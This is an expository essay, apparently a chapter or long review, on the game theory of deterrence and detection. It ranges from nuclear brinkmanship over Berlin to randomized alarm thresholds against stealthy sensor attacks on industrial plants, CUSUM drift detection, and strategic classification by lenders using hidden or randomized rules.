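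The result depends heavily on what each side expects. The blackmailer punishes a refusal because letting one pass would end the payments for good, and the victim pays because it expects punishment. The model also has an outcome in which the victim never pays and the blackmailer never runs the risk, so the device makes extortion possible but doesn't guarantee it. The victim in the model can only pay or refuse, whereas Khrushchev faced governments that could raise the risk themselves, and he did not get West Berlin even though his rockets would supposedly fly automatically.

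### When nuclear risk discourages the defender

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models what happens when the risk frightens the defender too. The defender first decides how strong to make its conventional forces. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something, and if it does, the defender gives way or fights. A war can end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for an accident.

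Deterrence requires that the challenger expect to lose by fighting and that the defender be willing to fight. Nuclear risk makes war worse for both, so it makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

Suppose an evenly matched war lasts about three months and each side loses 8 a year from fighting. Each side would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange, and the chance of one is 2 per cent for each year of war, which adds an expected loss of 2 a year. Both sides put the same value, *v*, on the thing in dispute. In this special case, under Schram's equations, the challenger holds back if the defender's chance of winning is at least *v*/10, and the defender is willing to fight if that chance is at least 1 − *v*/10. Without nuclear weapons, the 10 in both conditions becomes 8. The defender's chance of winning must meet the higher of the two requirements.

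| Value to each side | Chance of winning the defender needs, without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 70% |

When the prize is valuable, as Schram considers West Berlin to be, the challenger is hard to deter, and nuclear risk lets the defender manage with weaker forces. When the prize is worth little, the difficulty is the defender's own reluctance to resist, and it needs stronger forces to make up for the nuclear risk. Without nuclear weapons, a defender that can reach only 65 per cent would deter a challenge over the less valuable prize. With them, it gives way, and the challenger takes a prize that neither side values very much.

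Wars become rarer in the model as nuclear risk rises, partly because defenders concede. This is a problem for a nuclear state facing small encroachments, and it limits Schelling's argument, because a shared risk restrains the encroacher only if the defender is willing to share it. However, the challenger in the model makes only one attempt at one prize, and Schram leaves "gray-zone conflict" to future research. In a series of slices, a defender who judges a delayed convoy alone has even less at stake than the defender in the lower row, while one who sees it as part of a campaign for the whole city is in the upper row.

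Schram also finds that nuclear risk can push states towards shorter, more decisive fights, sometimes with larger forces. He cites the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution in little more than a week. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans might not have had time to intervene. Schram acknowledges that governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly, so the case is weak evidence that nuclear risk was one of them.

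The same logic implies a weakness in tripwires, because a garrison that falls quickly creates little risk of a nuclear exchange by itself. In the example, an evenly matched war carries about a 0.5 per cent chance of an exchange. A defender with only a 2 per cent chance of winning would lose within about a week, and the chance of an exchange would be roughly 0.04 per cent. The danger to the attacker comes from what the defender's government does after the garrison falls.

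### Whether leaders leave war to chance

Many scholars doubt that governments lose control of such decisions. The First World War is the usual example of a war that nobody chose, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and other leaders were still in control in July 1914 and chose to stop trying to prevent a war after weeks of negotiation. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a published discussion among political scientists, includes Jacques Hymans's account of this argument. Other historians dispute Trachtenberg's reading, but it matters here because he thinks the theory of inadvertent war rests largely on that one crisis.

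Berlin offers some support for Schelling. In October 1961, East German guards demanded papers from an American diplomat on his way to the opera in East Berlin. The demand was a very small provocation, but within a week American and Soviet tanks were facing each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Berlin Wall. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged private messages, and the tanks withdrew after about sixteen hours. The quarrel escalated much as Schelling would have expected, and then the leaders stopped it.

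The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser call this idea "the brinkmanship myth", because leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control. Joshua Rovner raises the possibility that such threats achieve nothing and aren't very dangerous.

Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott accept that someone must still decide to launch the first weapon, even after an accident. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope on which anyone might slip. Pauly and McDermott describe it as a series of ledges, where a climber who falls is hurt but can still choose whether to go further. They reply to the sceptics that this choice is itself uncertain. A leader who is angry, frightened or bent on revenge may do what a calm one would not, and may not know beforehand how they will act. Subordinates make choices too, as in 1944, when the British air marshal Arthur Harris refused a clear instruction to concentrate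 his bombers on German oil and transport and went on bombing cities.

This reply rescues much of Schelling's argument. An encroacher deciding whether to stop a convoy cares about the chance of war, and a 2 per cent chance is as bad whether it comes from a president losing his temper or a radar failing. The first strike that Kennedy's officials discussed in 1961 would have been deliberate. But the reply also makes the threat harder to use, because a defender can raise the risk of an accident by putting more troops on alert but has no comparable way to set the odds that its own leader will panic.

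Nobody has measured those odds. *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Kennedy's adviser Paul Nitze, says that the two countries "came very close to nuclear war" in 1961 and 1962, but the absence of a war is only weak evidence of how likely one was. If there had been ten crises as dangerous as Berlin, each with a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, the world would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them. With a 2 per cent chance in each, it would have had about an 82 per cent chance. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against very high risks, but it can't distinguish a risk of 2 per cent, which might deter an encroacher, from one close to zero, which would not.

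## A water-tank plant with a random alarm threshold

The operator of an industrial plant can choose exact odds and leave software to raise the alarm, whereas in Berlin nobody could set the odds of war precisely or be sure that a president would act on the roll of a die. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) worked out how an operator should randomise its alarm threshold and applied the answer to a simulated plant with four water tanks.

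The attacker in the model is an encroacher. It falsifies the plant's sensor readings so that the controller steers the water to the wrong level, and it tries to do this without setting off the alarm.

### Scores and false alarms

The controller uses a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading. For each sensor, the detector divides the gap between reading and prediction by the usual size of such gaps, then squares the result. The sum of these squares is the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. If one of two sensors is off by three times the usual gap and the other by the usual gap, the score is 9 + 1 = 10.

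Sensors are noisy, so the score sometimes crosses the threshold when nobody is attacking. Operators therefore describe a threshold by its mean time between false alarms. With two sensors, noise alone pushes the score above a threshold *J* with probability e^(−*J*/2) at each reading. A threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm every 100 readings on average, and 27.6 gives one every million. Tripling the threshold removes nearly all false alarms but lets an attacker push the score three times as high without triggering a response.

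The attacker can read and replace everything the sensors send. It sends the controller's prediction plus a small deviation it chooses. This removes the natural noise, so the attacker can set the score exactly and hold it just below any threshold it knows.

Umsonst and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the plant, the detector and the list of possible thresholds, since a patient attacker could learn these from sensor data or leaked documents. The attacker doesn't know which threshold is in use, and the operator draws a new one at the start of each period. Engineers call this a moving target defence. Some other versions switch between sensors or inject random signals into the plant, which can make it run worse. Changing the alarm threshold doesn't disturb the water because the threshold is outside the control loop.

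### A game with two thresholds

Suppose the operator has only two thresholds. With the strict one, the operator loses 4 per period to false alarms, and an attack worth 2 to the attacker gets through. With the loose one, the operator loses 1 per period to false alarms, and an attack worth 10 gets through. The operator loses whatever the attacker gains, and an attacker who is caught gains nothing. The operator's total loss is then as follows.

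| | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 |
| Loose threshold | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

If the threshold is always strict, the attacker makes the small attack every time and the operator loses 6. If it is always loose, the attacker makes the large attack and the operator loses 11.

Now suppose the threshold is strict with probability *s*. The small attack always gets through, so it is worth 2. The large attack gets through only when the threshold is loose, so it is worth (1 − *s*) × 10 on average. The attacker has no reason to prefer it as long as

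(1 − *s*) × 10 ≤ 2,

which means as long as *s* is at least 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. At 0.8, false alarms cost 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4, and the attack costs 2, for a total of 5.4.

When the threshold is strict 80 per cent of the time, the attacker still gets 2, the same as if it were always strict, but the operator has fewer false alarms. Making it strict more often would add false alarms without reducing the attacker's gain. If it were strict only 70 per cent of the time, the large attack would be worth 3 and the total would rise to 6.1.

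If the small attack is worth 8 instead of 2, being strict 20 per cent of the time is enough to deter the large attack. The large attack would gain the attacker only 2 more, and a modest chance of getting nothing offsets that. The operator's total loss is then 9.6, compared with 12 if it is always strict and 11 if it is always loose. Randomising improves on the loose rule, the better of the two fixed rules here, by cutting the attacker's gain from 10 to 8 in return for slightly more false alarms.

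In equilibrium, the attacker also randomizes, making the large attack 30 per cent of the time in both versions. At that rate, the loose threshold saves the operator 3 in false alarms but lets through an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 in damage, so the operator gains nothing by switching to it. If large attacks were less frequent, the operator would prefer the loose threshold.

In this game, the operator can publish its odds without losing anything, because a strict threshold 80 per cent of the time is its best choice even if the attacker knows the figure, but it must hide each draw. If the attacker could see the draw, it would make the large attack whenever the threshold was loose. The operator's expected loss would then be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 11, or 7, which is more than it would lose by always being strict. The same holds for the problem in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*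 (2026), where the defender chooses which sensors to deploy across a network. If the attacker can see the actual configuration before it moves, some fixed configuration is at least as good as any random one.

### When randomising is worthwhile

Randomising does not pay if attacks are rare enough. According to Umsonst and colleagues, a defender has reason to randomise if, and only if,

*C*(second-loosest) − *C*(loosest) ≤ π × *D*,

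where *C* is the cost of false alarms at each threshold, π is the chance that there is an attacker, and *D* is the damage from the largest attack that escapes the loosest threshold. In the example, this becomes 3 ≤ 10π, so randomising is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is at least 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, a permanently loose threshold costs 3 on average and the 80/20 mixture costs 3.8.

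The operator's best odds stay at 80/20 whenever the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent, because the operator sets them to make the large attack unattractive to an attacker who is already there. With a longer list of thresholds, though, the operator drops the strictest ones from its mixture as attacks become less likely.

### Six thresholds and four tanks

The simulated plant takes a reading every half second, and an attack lasts 1,000 readings (just over eight minutes). The operator can choose from six thresholds, with mean times between false alarms ranging from 10 readings to a million (nearly six days). The attacker's payoff is the square of how far it has pushed the water level by the end of the attack.

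The table shows the case where the operator faces one known type of attacker and is certain of an attack. The odds come from the paper, and the approximate attack values follow from them.

| Readings between false alarms | Cost of false alarms | Largest hidden attack | Chance the operator uses it | Chance the attacker aims just below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,320 | 270 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 432 | 530 | 33% | 47% |
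| 1,000 | 43 | 800 | 17% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 1,070 | 10% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 1,330 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 1,600 | 33% | 0.02% |

The operator never uses the strictest threshold, because its false alarms do more harm than any attack. It chooses among the other thresholds with probabilities that give every attack the same average payoff. For example, the largest attack has three times the payoff of the one that always gets through, so it must fail two times in three. The attacker responds by making one of the two smallest attacks about 96 per cent of the time.

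Under this mixture, the operator loses about 152 to false alarms. Always using the 100-reading threshold would hold the attacker to the same gain of about 530, but the operator would lose 432 to false alarms. The best fixed threshold is the 1,000-reading one, with a total loss of about 840. The mixture's total loss is about 690, nearly a fifth less, because reducing the attacker's gain from 800 to 530 more than offsets the greater loss from false alarms.

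Umsonst and colleagues also studied an operator who doesn't know which tank the attacker wants to disturb. When all four tanks were equally likely targets, the operator used the loosest threshold half the time and stopped using the 100-reading one. The operator chose each threshold with the same probability whether the chance of an attack was 40 or 100 per cent. When the attacker was almost certain to aim at one of the two tanks where it could do most harm, the operator again used the 100-reading threshold, with a probability of one in three.

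These results are calculations for a simulated plant with a false-alarm cost chosen for illustration, so a real operator would have to estimate its own costs. The results show how much randomising could save if the attacker reasons as the model assumes. In this plant, the two loosest thresholds cause so few false alarms that the operator should randomise between them even if the chance of an attack is only about one in 4,000.

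### Attackers who keep what they take

The attacker in the tank model holds back mainly because detection would mean losing everything. Umsonst and colleagues call this total loss a strong assumption that mostly benefits the defender. They justify it by arguing that operators of critical infrastructure must stop a detected attack quickly, and that an attacker who has spent heavily on getting in does not want to be exposed.

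Suppose instead that, in the two-threshold game, an attacker caught making the large attack still keeps half of the gain it sought. The large attack is then worth at least 5 however strict the operator is, so the attacker never settles for a payoff of 2. Randomising no longer helps, and the operator does best by always being strict, with a total loss of 9.

A separate penalty for being caught can restore the threat. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies attackers who keep their reward but receive a fixed penalty if the defender detects them. For example, someone who spreads a malicious app may have made money before the store removes it, but loses the chance to make more. The defender must decide from each user's behavior whether that user is an attacker.

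In one of their examples, a user can access a valuable server up to 100 times. Normal users access it 20 times on average, and one user in five is an attacker. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if caught. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm.

The defender should give each threshold in a long range the same probability, 1/120. Within this range, one more access gains the attacker 1 but adds a 1/120 chance of losing 120, so the average gain is zero. More generally, each threshold's probability is the extra reward for reaching it divided by the attacker's loss if detected. The formulas imply that the range starts just above 23 accesses, and that the defender lets everyone through about 36 per cent of the time. An attacker can therefore make 23 accesses safely, and cannot do better on average by making more.

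The defender sometimes uses a threshold of 90, even though a normal user would practically never reach it, because high thresholds make the risk of detection keep rising with every access. If the defender used only thresholds up to 50, an attacker who went past 50 could go all the way to 100 at no extra risk. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) had already found that the defender uses such high thresholds in a simpler game about a spy hiding among spammers.

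The attacker imitates normal users within the range. It chooses each number of accesses in proportion to how often normal users do, so 24 accesses are as suspicious as 40. In the example, any count in the range leaves the defender about 54 per cent sure that it is facing an attacker. At that probability, a defender who loses 140 from a false alarm and 120 from a missed attack expects to lose the same amount whether or not it raises the alarm.

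A defender who watches several kinds of behaviour should apply thresholds to the reward an attacker would get from the whole combination. Many standard classifiers instead combine the signals by a fixed formula, whatever the attacker wants. If the attacker's reward doesn't match that formula, the attacker can find combinations that are rewarding but look harmless.

Dritsoula and colleagues also tested the value of secrecy. Their defender first counted only accesses to the valuable server, then added a second check, the share of a user's connections to other machines that failed. That share tends to be high when someone is scanning for weaknesses. The defender did considerably better while the attacker was unaware of the second check. Most of that improvement disappeared once the attacker knew about it, but the defender still did better than with one check.

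### One attack for each draw

The tank model also assumes that every attack finishes before the next draw. A longer attack would be easier to stop. If the large attack in the two-threshold game had to continue through two draws to succeed, it would fail unless both draws gave the loose threshold. The operator would then need to be strict only about 55 per cent of the time. But changing the threshold means reconfiguring the system, which can be costly in a large plant, so operators will not want to do it often.

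Allowing several attacks before the threshold is redrawn creates the opposite problem, because the attacker can use the first attack to learn the threshold. Suppose the attacker can attack twice per draw and can return after being caught on the first attempt. Two small attacks are worth 4. If the attacker tries a large attack first, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, learns that the threshold is loose and makes another large attack, for a total of 20. Otherwise it is caught, learns that the threshold is strict and makes a small attack worth 2. This plan is worth 5.6 on average, so the 80/20 mixture no longer deters the large attack. If getting caught ends the attacker's access for good, the plan is worth 4 on average, the same as two small attacks.

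The attacker might also learn from the false alarms which threshold was drawn. The sensor data do not reveal it, as Umsonst and colleagues point out, but an attacker who could see the alarms would soon know. In the time one attack takes, the 100-reading threshold produces about ten false alarms, while the loosest one almost certainly produces none.

A fixed secret threshold is more exposed to this kind of learning. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) models a defender who shuts down a computer network when the number of security alerts reaches a threshold, and an attacker who tries to infect as many machines as possible and leave before that happens. The defender's best threshold follows from how often attacks and innocent activity cause alerts, so an attacker who knows those rates can calculate it. An attacker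 who knows nothing can estimate it through repeated attempts. In the simulations, attackers who knew everything did much better, and those with limited knowledge did very poorly unless they could explore first.

An attacker who repeatedly tests a randomised threshold learns only the odds of each value. *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026) also uses a random threshold, for radio monitors listening for a hidden transmission. For each block of signal, the monitors' control centre randomly picks both a threshold and how long to average over. The sender and its helper, a jammer, know the odds of each combination but not which one is in use.

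### Small steps and the running total

Randomising the threshold does not stop salami tactics, even if all these assumptions hold. The smallest attack in the two-threshold game always gets through, so an attacker who repeats it for 50 periods takes a total of 100 without risking an alarm. The operator of a water tank may be able to correct each disturbance before the next one, but the detector tests each reading separately, so it won't detect the pattern.

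Engineers often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detector against slow sabotage. It keeps a running total, *S*, which it updates after each score *z*:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *z* − *b*).

The detector subtracts an allowance *b* from its running total each time, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. Murguia and Ruths (2017) explain in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that the allowance must be large enough to absorb ordinary noise. Otherwise the total eventually climbs to any alarm level, even without an attack.

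Suppose that *b* is 1 and the alarm sounds above 5. An attacker who takes steps of 1.5 adds 0.5 to the total each time. The total reaches 5 at the tenth step and 5.5 at the eleventh, which sets off the alarm. By then the attacker has taken 16.5. Steps of 0.9 never set it off, because the total returns to zero every time. After 100 such steps the attacker has taken 90.

CUSUM therefore limits the total amount by which an attacker can exceed the allowance, but not how long the attacker can keep using the allowance. Over *n* readings, an attacker can take at most *n* + 5 without an alarm, for example by taking 6 on the first reading and 1 on every reading after that. The allowance is meant for innocent noise, but an attacker who replaces the sensor readings can remove the noise and use the whole allowance.

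This is still a big improvement on judging each reading separately. Murguia and Ruths measured the advantage of keeping a history by tuning CUSUM and a single-reading detector to the same false-alarm rate, then calculating how far an attacker could disturb a simulated chemical reactor without triggering each one. For electricity grids, *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) likewise describes CUSUM as more sensitive to small, persistent deviations.

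*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) shows that a standard test based on squared changes cannot detect a slow drift in the extreme case where the operator watches the plant continuously. Over a very short interval, noise moves a reading much further than the drift does, so the squared changes measure only the noise. A test that uses the full record can still detect the drift.

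A patient attacker can also exploit the operator's wish to avoid false alarms. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) analysed an attacker who knows the operator's target for the mean time between false alarms, γ, and chooses the speed of its drift accordingly. The damage is the speed multiplied by the average time to detection. It is greatest when the speed is proportional to 1/√γ, and it then grows in proportion to √γ.

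Suppose false alarms occur once every 10,000 units of time. Under the paper's formulas, a conspicuous drift of 1 per unit of time does about 15 units of damage before CUSUM detects it, while a drift of 0.01 does about 56. If the operator allows only one false alarm every million units of time, the conspicuous drift does about 24 units of damage and a drift of 0.001 does about 563, so cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 makes the hidden attack about ten times as harmful.

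The eventual alarm is also weak evidence of an attack. With the slow drift, it takes about 5,600 units of time on average in the first case, compared with 10,000 when there is no attack. The model also favors the defender, because it assumes a detector tuned to the exact speed of the drift, which a real operator would not know.

Lowering the alarm level speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. *OT-DETECT* (2026) presents a CUSUM-type detector and proves a limit on the detector's average delay that grows roughly in proportion to the alarm level.

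Checking the direction of deviations can work better. Ordinary noise falls above and below the prediction about equally often, so steps of 0.9 that always push the same way leave a pattern. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a detector that keeps a running record of each deviation's direction and catches some attacks that CUSUM misses.

Some attackers leave much less evidence. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), the attacker disturbs the plant and subtracts the visible effect from the readings, so CUSUM often has no deviations to add up. A small discrepancy remains if the attacker's model of the plant is imperfect, but noise can hide it. PASAD, a detector that looks for departures from the plant's usual pattern of readings, consistently did better than CUSUM against these attacks.

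An operator could also combine a running total with random draws. Suppose it normally uses an allowance of 1 but cuts this to 0.5 for stretches of 100 readings that start at random times. Steps of 0.9 would then set off the alarm at the thirteenth reading of such a stretch. To be sure of avoiding the alarm, the attacker would have to keep every step to 0.55 or less, even if the strict stretches were rare. The operator would have more false alarms during those stretches, and the attacker could still take steps of 0.55 indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

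## Credit classifiers and Chilean fish markets as tests of hidden and random rules

A saboteur at a water plant usually has to work out the alarm threshold alone, but thousands of loan applicants can compare results and adjust their finances to pass a lender's approval rule. Lending is therefore a good way to test whether people learn a hidden rule, and how much a random rule still achieves once they know the odds. The lender is the defender, an applicant who can't repay but arranges to look as if they can is an encroacher, and refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is a false alarm.

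Most of the evidence on lending comes from theory and simulation. A large trial in Chilean fish markets measured how real people respond to predictable and unpredictable inspections.

### Applicants who adjust to pass

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules where people can spend effort or money to change the details they are judged on and get a better result. For example, opening another credit card reduces the share of available credit a person uses, which can raise their credit score without making them more likely to repay a loan.

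In the standard model, which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the lender publishes its rule. Each applicant then makes the easiest change that will pass it, if the loan is worth the effort. The lender foresees this and raises its bar. Suppose that people with a true score above 0 would repay, that a loan is worth 2 units of effort to each applicant, and that raising one's apparent score by a point takes 1 unit. If the lender sets the bar at 2, everyone with a true score between 0 and 2 raises their apparent score to 2 and passes, while nobody below 0 finds it worth the effort. The lender makes no mistakes, but many good applicants have to spend effort looking better than they are.

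Hardt and colleagues assumed that applicants know the rule, since secrets leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that keeps its scoring method secret. A crowdsourcing project collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the method.

### How secrecy can hurt the lender

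When applicants have to guess the bar, a small error can lead the lender to wrongly reject many of them. Suppose the bar in the example is still 2, but applicants think it is 1.9. Everyone with a true score between 0 and 1.9 stops at 1.9, and the lender rejects them all. If scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the lender wrongly rejects about 48 per cent of all applicants. If applicants think the bar is 2.1, only people with true scores between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the lender wrongly rejects about 4 per cent.

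Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants must guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. They ran a simulation with this example's set-up, in which applicants estimated the bar from a sample of earlier decisions. The price was about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a few decisions and still about 30 points when they saw 100, even though their estimates were by then almost exact.

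Hiding the bar also makes the lender's own task harder. The lender chose a bar of 2 because it could predict how informed applicants would respond, and it loses that ability when applicants don't know the bar.

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Hiding the rule raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few earlier decisions to learn from, and by about 4 points when they had 4,096. With little information, roughly half of the good applicants who would have passed under a published rule failed. Some simulated applicants learned from their contacts on Prosper's social network. One would have got a loan with accurate details but, because almost all of their contacts had been rejected, decided to change those details and lost the loan as a result.

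These applicants changed their details only in the simulation, and the site's risk scores determined who counted as a good applicant. The figures are therefore more useful as an illustration of how secrecy can backfire than as a measure of how much harm it does in real lending. Secrecy can help a lender if it mostly deters people who would not repay. A lender that knows what applicants believe can also set its approval threshold to suit those beliefs.

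Secrecy causes another problem when the lender keeps changing its rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model applicants who can see only past rules, as students can see last year's admission scores. The applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the next. With γ at 0.9, a new rule takes seven rounds to outweigh all the earlier ones combined. Until then, good applicants may keep adjusting to a rule that no longer applies, and the lender keeps rejecting them.

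In the worst case, this multiplies the lender's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example. Confused applicants can also make changes that don't help them, which makes it harder for the lender to work out their original details and learn from its mistakes. Shao and colleagues prove these results for lenders that don't randomise. A typical lender would do better than the worst case.

### Revealing part of the rule

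A lender can also publish a list of possible rules and keep secret which one it will use. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this works perfectly. Applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those with at least 1.9 deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point added to a score costs 1. If the lender publishes a bar of 2, everyone who starts above 1 gains by raising their score to it. The 45 per cent of applicants who start between 1 and 1.9 then pass without deserving to, so the lender is right 55 per cent of the time.

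Now suppose the lender says only that the bar is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants put the chance of 1.8 at 90 per cent. Most of those with lower scores either do nothing or raise their scores to 1.8. Only people who start at 1.9 or above make the effort to reach 2, because they already clear the likelier bar and need at most another 0.1 to be sure of passing. The real bar is 2, so the lender classifies every applicant correctly.

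This depends on applicants being badly mistaken. Once one person who stopped at 1.8 tells the others about being rejected, they know the bar is 2, and the lender is back to 55 per cent.

The result changes if applicants think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere in a range. If the range is more than 1 point wide, the added chance of passing is too small to justify raising a score, so nobody does. If it is narrower, everyone who finds it worthwhile raises their score to the top of the range. The lender then gets the same result as if it had published a bar at the top. Similarly, an encroacher facing a narrow range of possible red lines stops at the bottom of it.

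Cohen and colleagues also show that if the lender's bar is at least as high as the true standard, keeping it completely secret never lets through more undeserving applicants than publishing it does. They find that publishing the bar never turns away more deserving applicants than any partial disclosure does. A lender that mainly fears bad loans therefore has a reason to conceal its bar, while one that mainly wants to avoid rejecting deserving applicants should publish it.

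Cautious applicants may adjust only if they can pass every rule the lender lists. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, find that hiding the exact cutoff within a range can discourage these applicants from gaming but can't raise the lender's maximum accuracy. Listing several different rules can raise it. In one of their examples, a firm says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so a candidate who is good at only one must prepare for the other or risk failing. In a simulation, the lender was right 88.4 per cent of the time with one published rule, 94.5 per cent with two and 99.2 per cent with three. More ambiguity wasn't always better, because it can also deter applicants who deserve to pass.

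### Tossing a coin between two rules

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, propose that the lender publish several rules and the odds of each, then randomly draw one for each applicant. Applicants must finalize their details before the draw. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from one in which applicants see the draw first and can adjust to the rule drawn.

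A lender that picks between rules at random, with well-chosen odds, can't do worse than with the best single rule, since it could give that rule odds of 100 per cent. Whether it does better depends on how applicants respond. Suppose a loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and the lender tosses a coin between rules A and B. A change that lets the applicant pass only one of the rules is worth $100 on average.

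| | Cost of passing A | Cost of passing B | Cost of passing both | Response to either rule alone | Response to the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | $80 | $150 | $230 | Passes it | Passes only A |
| Deterrence | $120 | $150 | $270 | Passes it | Changes nothing |
| Settling | Already passes | $140 | $140 | Passes it | Changes nothing |

In dilution, the applicant could afford to pass either rule but not both. Passing A alone costs $80 and has an expected value of $100, so the applicant passes A and gets a loan half the time instead of every time. In deterrence, neither change is worth making for an even chance of a loan, so the applicant gives up. In settling, the applicant already has an even chance of a loan and won't pay $140 to add $100 of expected value.

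Applicants who would repay make the same calculations, so the coin toss can discourage them too. Discouraging one of them adds as much error as discouraging a bad risk removes, so the coin toss helps only if most of the people it discourages are bad risks. The best pairs combine two accurate rules that use different information, so gaming one gives an applicant little help with the other.

The coin toss can also work with two bars on the same score, if they are far enough apart. Suppose reaching the lower bar costs $50 and the higher one $170. An applicant stops at the lower bar, because going further costs another $120 and adds only $100 in expected value. If the higher bar costs only $120 to reach, the applicant continues to it, and the lender would do just as well using that bar for everyone.

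Geary and Gouk give an exact condition for when a coin toss beats the best single rule:

error with the coin toss = error with the best rule + (*E*ₐ + *E*ᵦ − *Λ*)/2.

Here *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ are the amounts by which each rule's error rate exceeds the best rule's. *Λ* is the reduction in error from mixing. It equals the sum of the two rules' error rates when applicants respond to each alone, minus twice the error rate with the coin toss. The coin toss is better whenever *Λ* is larger than *E*ₐ + *E*ᵦ.

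They tested the idea on data about credit card fraud, borrowers in financial distress and house prices, and simulated the gaming. Their rules were decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each dataset, they built a pool of accurate trees, sampled 2,000 pairs, and compared the best pair with the best single tree.

The coin toss raised accuracy by up to 0.13 on the fraud data, 0.08 on the borrower data and 0.15 on the house prices. On the fraud data, the two trees together had 0.072 more error than two copies of the best tree, but mixing reduced error by 0.332, and half the difference is the 0.13 gain. These are best-case figures because Geary and Gouk measured them on a single split of each dataset and at the gaming cost that made the gap largest.

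The gains appeared only when changing one's details was moderately hard. If it is very hard, nobody does it and the lender has nothing to deter. If it is very easy, everyone can pass both rules, and accuracy falls to that of a guess. At one intermediate level of difficulty, the coin toss did slightly worse than the single tree on the borrower data.

Two rules gave most of the benefit. Adding more helped modestly on the fraud data and sometimes reduced accuracy on the other two datasets. Geary and Gouk tried only equal odds for each rule, so unequal odds might do better.

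### When applicants pool their results

Geary and Gouk had simulated applicants share their results to see how long secrecy lasts. The applicants knew of six candidate trees, or a shorter list if the lender had disclosed part of the answer. Each applicant in turn reported their details and the lender's decision, and 5 per cent of the reports were wrong. Later applicants used all the earlier reports to estimate which tree or mixture the lender was using.

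Applicants who pool their results can quickly work out which decision tree is in use. If two trees disagree about an applicant, one report of the result multiplies the odds in favour of the tree that predicted it by 19, even if 5 per cent of reports are wrong. Two such reports that agree multiply the odds by 361. Reports about people on whom the trees agree don't help tell the trees apart, so applicants need more reports in total.

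On the fraud data, the concealed single tree was at first at least as accurate as the published coin toss. Within 100 reports, its accuracy fell to what it would have been if the lender had published the tree, which was lower than the coin toss's accuracy. On the other two datasets, secrecy had a much larger initial advantage, but this also disappeared as reports accumulated.

The coin toss kept its advantage because there was nothing more to learn. On the fraud data, applicants eventually estimated that each tree had a one-half chance of being used, which the lender could have told them at the start. Hiding these odds gave the lender some extra accuracy, but only temporarily. On the other datasets, some trees remained hard to tell apart, and the coin toss still did better in the end than the best single tree.

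Cautious applicants were less likely to expose the hidden rule. They changed their details only when they could pass every candidate rule, so they rarely ended up where the rules disagreed, and their results revealed little about which one was in use. On the borrower and house-price data, they never identified the hidden tree just by watching. When applicants had a 5 per cent chance of deliberately testing a point of disagreement, they identified it on those data too. This kind of probing is easier for a group than for a lone encroacher, because one member is rejected and everyone else learns from it.

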